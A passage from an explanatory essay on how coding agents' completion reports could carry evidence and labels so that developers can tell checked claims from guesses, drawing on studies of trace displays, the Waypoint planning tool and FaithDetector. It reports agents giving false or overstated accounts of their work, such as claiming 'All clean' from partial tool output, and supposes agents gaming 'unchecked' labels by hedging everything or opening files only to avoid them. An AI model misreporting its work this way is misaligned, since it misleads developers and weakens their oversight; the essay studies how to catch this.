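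For the licence, the record could show whether the agent had opened the text and which version it had read, and so whether it had grounds for its statement. The agent could still be wrong about whether the licence permits the company's plans, because it could have read the right file and misunderstood it. A detector that compared the report with the session might make the same mistake.

### Reports that carry their evidence

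Another approach is to let the user check the agent's work. In Google's Antigravity, a development environment for coding agents, agents produce Artifacts, including task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings. Google says these let users verify the agent's logic "at a glance" instead of scrolling through raw tool calls. According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent also writes a walkthrough after it finishes coding, which explains what it did and verifies the results.

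Some of these artifacts are better evidence than others. A browser recording shows what happened on the screen, although the agent may have chosen what to record. A walkthrough only adds more claims by the agent. To avoid this problem, Vercel's *Package the Proof*, a lesson for people who build coding agents, replaces the agent's loose summary with a structured record of which commands ran, whether they passed and what useful output they gave. Fullstory suggests attaching before-and-after screenshots of a fix to the pull request so that reviewers can compare them.

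Evidence of this kind would have exposed some of the false reports that Yang and colleagues studied. One agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and formatting problems, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported "All clean". The line shows that the tool ran and changed nothing, but it doesn't show whether the tool found problems, and a later check did find a formatting error. A reader who saw the line beside the claim could have noticed that it didn't support the claim.

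In other cases a link would have made a false claim look better. The agent that pushed its work to the wrong repository had passed 225 tests, so it could have linked to a genuine log. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that a report should name the version of the code, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the supporting record and anything still unverified. For the plugin that passed a test with a stand-in program and then hung, their suggested report gives the test result and adds that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

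They haven't tested whether such reports change what readers believe or do. The makers' pages for Antigravity and Fullstory describe features but include no such tests. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how to display an agent's work.

### Finding errors or feeling surer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising a web-browsing agent's work before they built their final display: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist that gave the requirements for a correct answer and then the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked summary and 15 with the checklist.

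Each design was tested on different tasks, so the tasks could explain the ranking. The participants' reasons are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and some cited the evidence. One wrote of a wrong answer that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". When a piece of information came with several screenshots, participants didn't always look at all of them.

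The final display combined the checklist with links into the full trace, the agent's step-by-step account of its work. Twelve people each judged four answers with this display and four with an ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts below can be calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
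| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants found the same number of errors with either display. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 35 correct judgements to 37, only because they rejected fewer right answers.

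The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubts were a useful warning. The new display removed this difference. The size of the effect is uncertain, but a tool that removes justified doubt could do harm even if accuracy stays the same.

The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement. This made the agent's claims look like verified facts, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. A display that ticked only what the program had confirmed independently might do better, but they didn't test one.

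### Commitments in a plan

Waypoint, the planning tool that Felder and colleagues built, comes closer to separating what an agent knows from what it assumes. It shows the agent's plan in its own pane in the code editor. Each assumption is listed with its basis, which may be a particular file, a named outside source or a check the agent will run later. The plan labels any assumption without such a basis as a mere assertion and must state what follows if it is wrong, unless a later check will test it. The plan also lists criteria for finished work and separates those a command can test from those that need a person's judgement.

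Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They made 20 requests for tests, criteria or supporting evidence with Waypoint and 6 with the ordinary mode. When agents then carried out all the plans, they fulfilled 31 of the 33 requirements that developers had added to the Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 added to the others.

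This is a better result than any of the trace displays achieved, because the work itself changed. The researchers planted no false claims, so the result doesn't show that people recognised more of them. The two sets of commitments also differed in kind, and Waypoint gave the agents extra instructions during implementation, so the plan pane may explain only part of the change.

With Waypoint, the developers also trusted the planning tool more (an average of 3.81 on a five-point scale, versus 3.25 without it) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unsupervised (3.88 versus 3.38). But they did no better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan. Some of the added confidence may have been deserved, because the agents kept to the Waypoint plans well, but the developers couldn't have known this when they gave their ratings. They also spent an average of 18.0 minutes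 reviewing and revising a plan with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 minutes without it.

Waypoint does not fully separate permission from belief. A developer can reject an assumption, but the tool treats every assumption she leaves alone as accepted. A single click on "Accept plan" therefore authorises the work and also accepts any claim in the plan that she didn't read. Felder and colleagues chose this design to spare people a long series of confirmations.

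After the work is done, Waypoint attaches a command, its output or a log to each criterion that the agent tested. The agents marked 161 criteria as complete in this way and left 49 for human judgement. Participants finished the study when they accepted a plan, so nobody knows whether they would have opened the logs.

### One voice for acting and another for advice

A product could also answer licence questions in a different panel from the one that reports edits, or under a different name. Lopez and colleagues' smart-home experiment gives some reason to try this. Trust in the working rooms rose when one voice controlled the whole house but stayed level when each room had its own voice. No published experiment appears to have tested separate voices for a coding agent's actions and its advice.

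Separate names could also mislead users by hiding that the same model writes both the edits and the advice. Separate panels with the same name seem safer, because they show that edits and advice are different kinds of statement without suggesting that they come from different sources.

### The invoice session with labelled claims

These pieces could be combined in the auto-mode version of the invoice session, where the edit runs without a prompt. The program would attach what it can establish from its own records before the developer sees the report.

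| The agent's claim | What the program attaches | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It corrected the rounding in the discount file | The changed lines | Whether the new rounding is right |
| The tests pass | The command, the version of the code, the packages tested and the full log | Whether these tests are enough |
| Discounts are correct in every currency | The currencies that appear in the tests | All other currencies |
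| The licence allows commercial use | "Unchecked: no licence text opened in this session" | The whole claim |

It is important that the program writes the labels, because if the agent wrote them, "unchecked" and "tests pass" would be two more claims for the developer to believe or doubt. A program can reliably record that a command ran or that the agent opened a file, so the labels should be limited to facts like these. If the agent had read the licence, the label should be "opened", with the file and version, because "verified" would overstate what the program recorded.

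The log also helps with the honest mistake described earlier, in which `npm test` covered only one of the repository's two packages. If the names of the tested packages appear next to the claim, the developer can see that one is missing without opening the log. A link alone wouldn't be enough, because she would have to open the log and notice which tests were missing.

The currency claim is harder to check because a program can't easily work out which currencies a set of tests covers. A model like FaithDetector would have to compare the claim with the tests and the record. Its label would be a judgement that is sometimes wrong, so the display should distinguish it from the facts in the other rows.

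Simple rules will produce errors too. If the agent learned the licence's name from a configuration file, the label "no licence text opened" would be true but would make the claim look weaker than it is. The developer would then spend a few minutes checking the licence. An agent could also open the file just to avoid the label, without using what it read, so a missing label wouldn't prove that the agent had good grounds.

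With this design she no longer has to approve the edit to feel informed about it, and she can let the agent work uninterrupted. She focuses on the other currencies and the licence, which nobody has checked. It is uncertain whether real developers would do the same, and there are two good reasons to doubt it.

### Labels that people stop reading

Users may get used to labels, as they did to permission prompts. In interviews by Felder and colleagues, one practitioner said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In Skitka's flight experiments, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and a label beside every claim probably wouldn't either.

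People probably stop paying attention to warnings sooner when the warnings rarely matter. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a prompt rarely leads them to change anything. FaithDetector, by contrast, raised slightly more than one warning per report (463 over 409 reports), and about nine in ten were correct. A developer who followed up on these warnings would usually find a real problem, so she would probably keep reading them.

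The developer is more likely to start ignoring the "unchecked" label. A capable model often guesses correctly, so most claims with the label could be true. If 95% were, she would look up 20 claims on average to find one error, and she might reasonably stop checking unless an error would have serious consequences. A product could limit the label to claims that affect a decision, such as whether to ship. Yang and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that determine what people accept, merge or deploy.

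Agents could also make the labels useless by describing all their work as unverified. They would never overclaim, but users couldn't tell which parts had been checked. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing three versions of an agent's report, one that overstates the work, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much, and giving only the accurate version a good score.

### When good evidence lends credit to a guess

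The other worry is that the log beside "the tests pass" will make the licence claim more believable, although it has nothing to do with licences. Consistent with this, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study often checked the parts of an answer that were easy to settle, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

As a rough illustration, suppose the developer gives the test report an 80% chance of being true and the licence claim 60%, and the log raises the first figure to 98%. If three-tenths of that 18-point gain carries over, the most suggested by the experiment with three unrelated tasks, her estimate for the licence claim rises to about 65%. The "unchecked" label would then have to lower that estimate by more than 5 points to cancel the effect of the log.

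It probably would if she read it, because it tells her that the agent had no text in front of it. The greater danger is a claim with no label. FaithDetector can justify some extra belief in the claims it checked and left unflagged, since only 3.3% of those were unfaithful. It offers no such assurance about claims that the record can't settle, and if the display leaves both kinds unmarked, the user can't tell them apart. A design therefore needs one mark for "checked, no problem found" and another for "nothing to check this against".

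Researchers could measure the spillover by giving all participants the same sentence about the licence but showing only half of them logs and changed lines for the other claims. If that half rated the licence claim as more likely to be true, the evidence for the other claims would have made them more confident in a claim it didn't support. Repeating the comparison with the "unchecked" label in place would show whether the label is enough to remove this effect.
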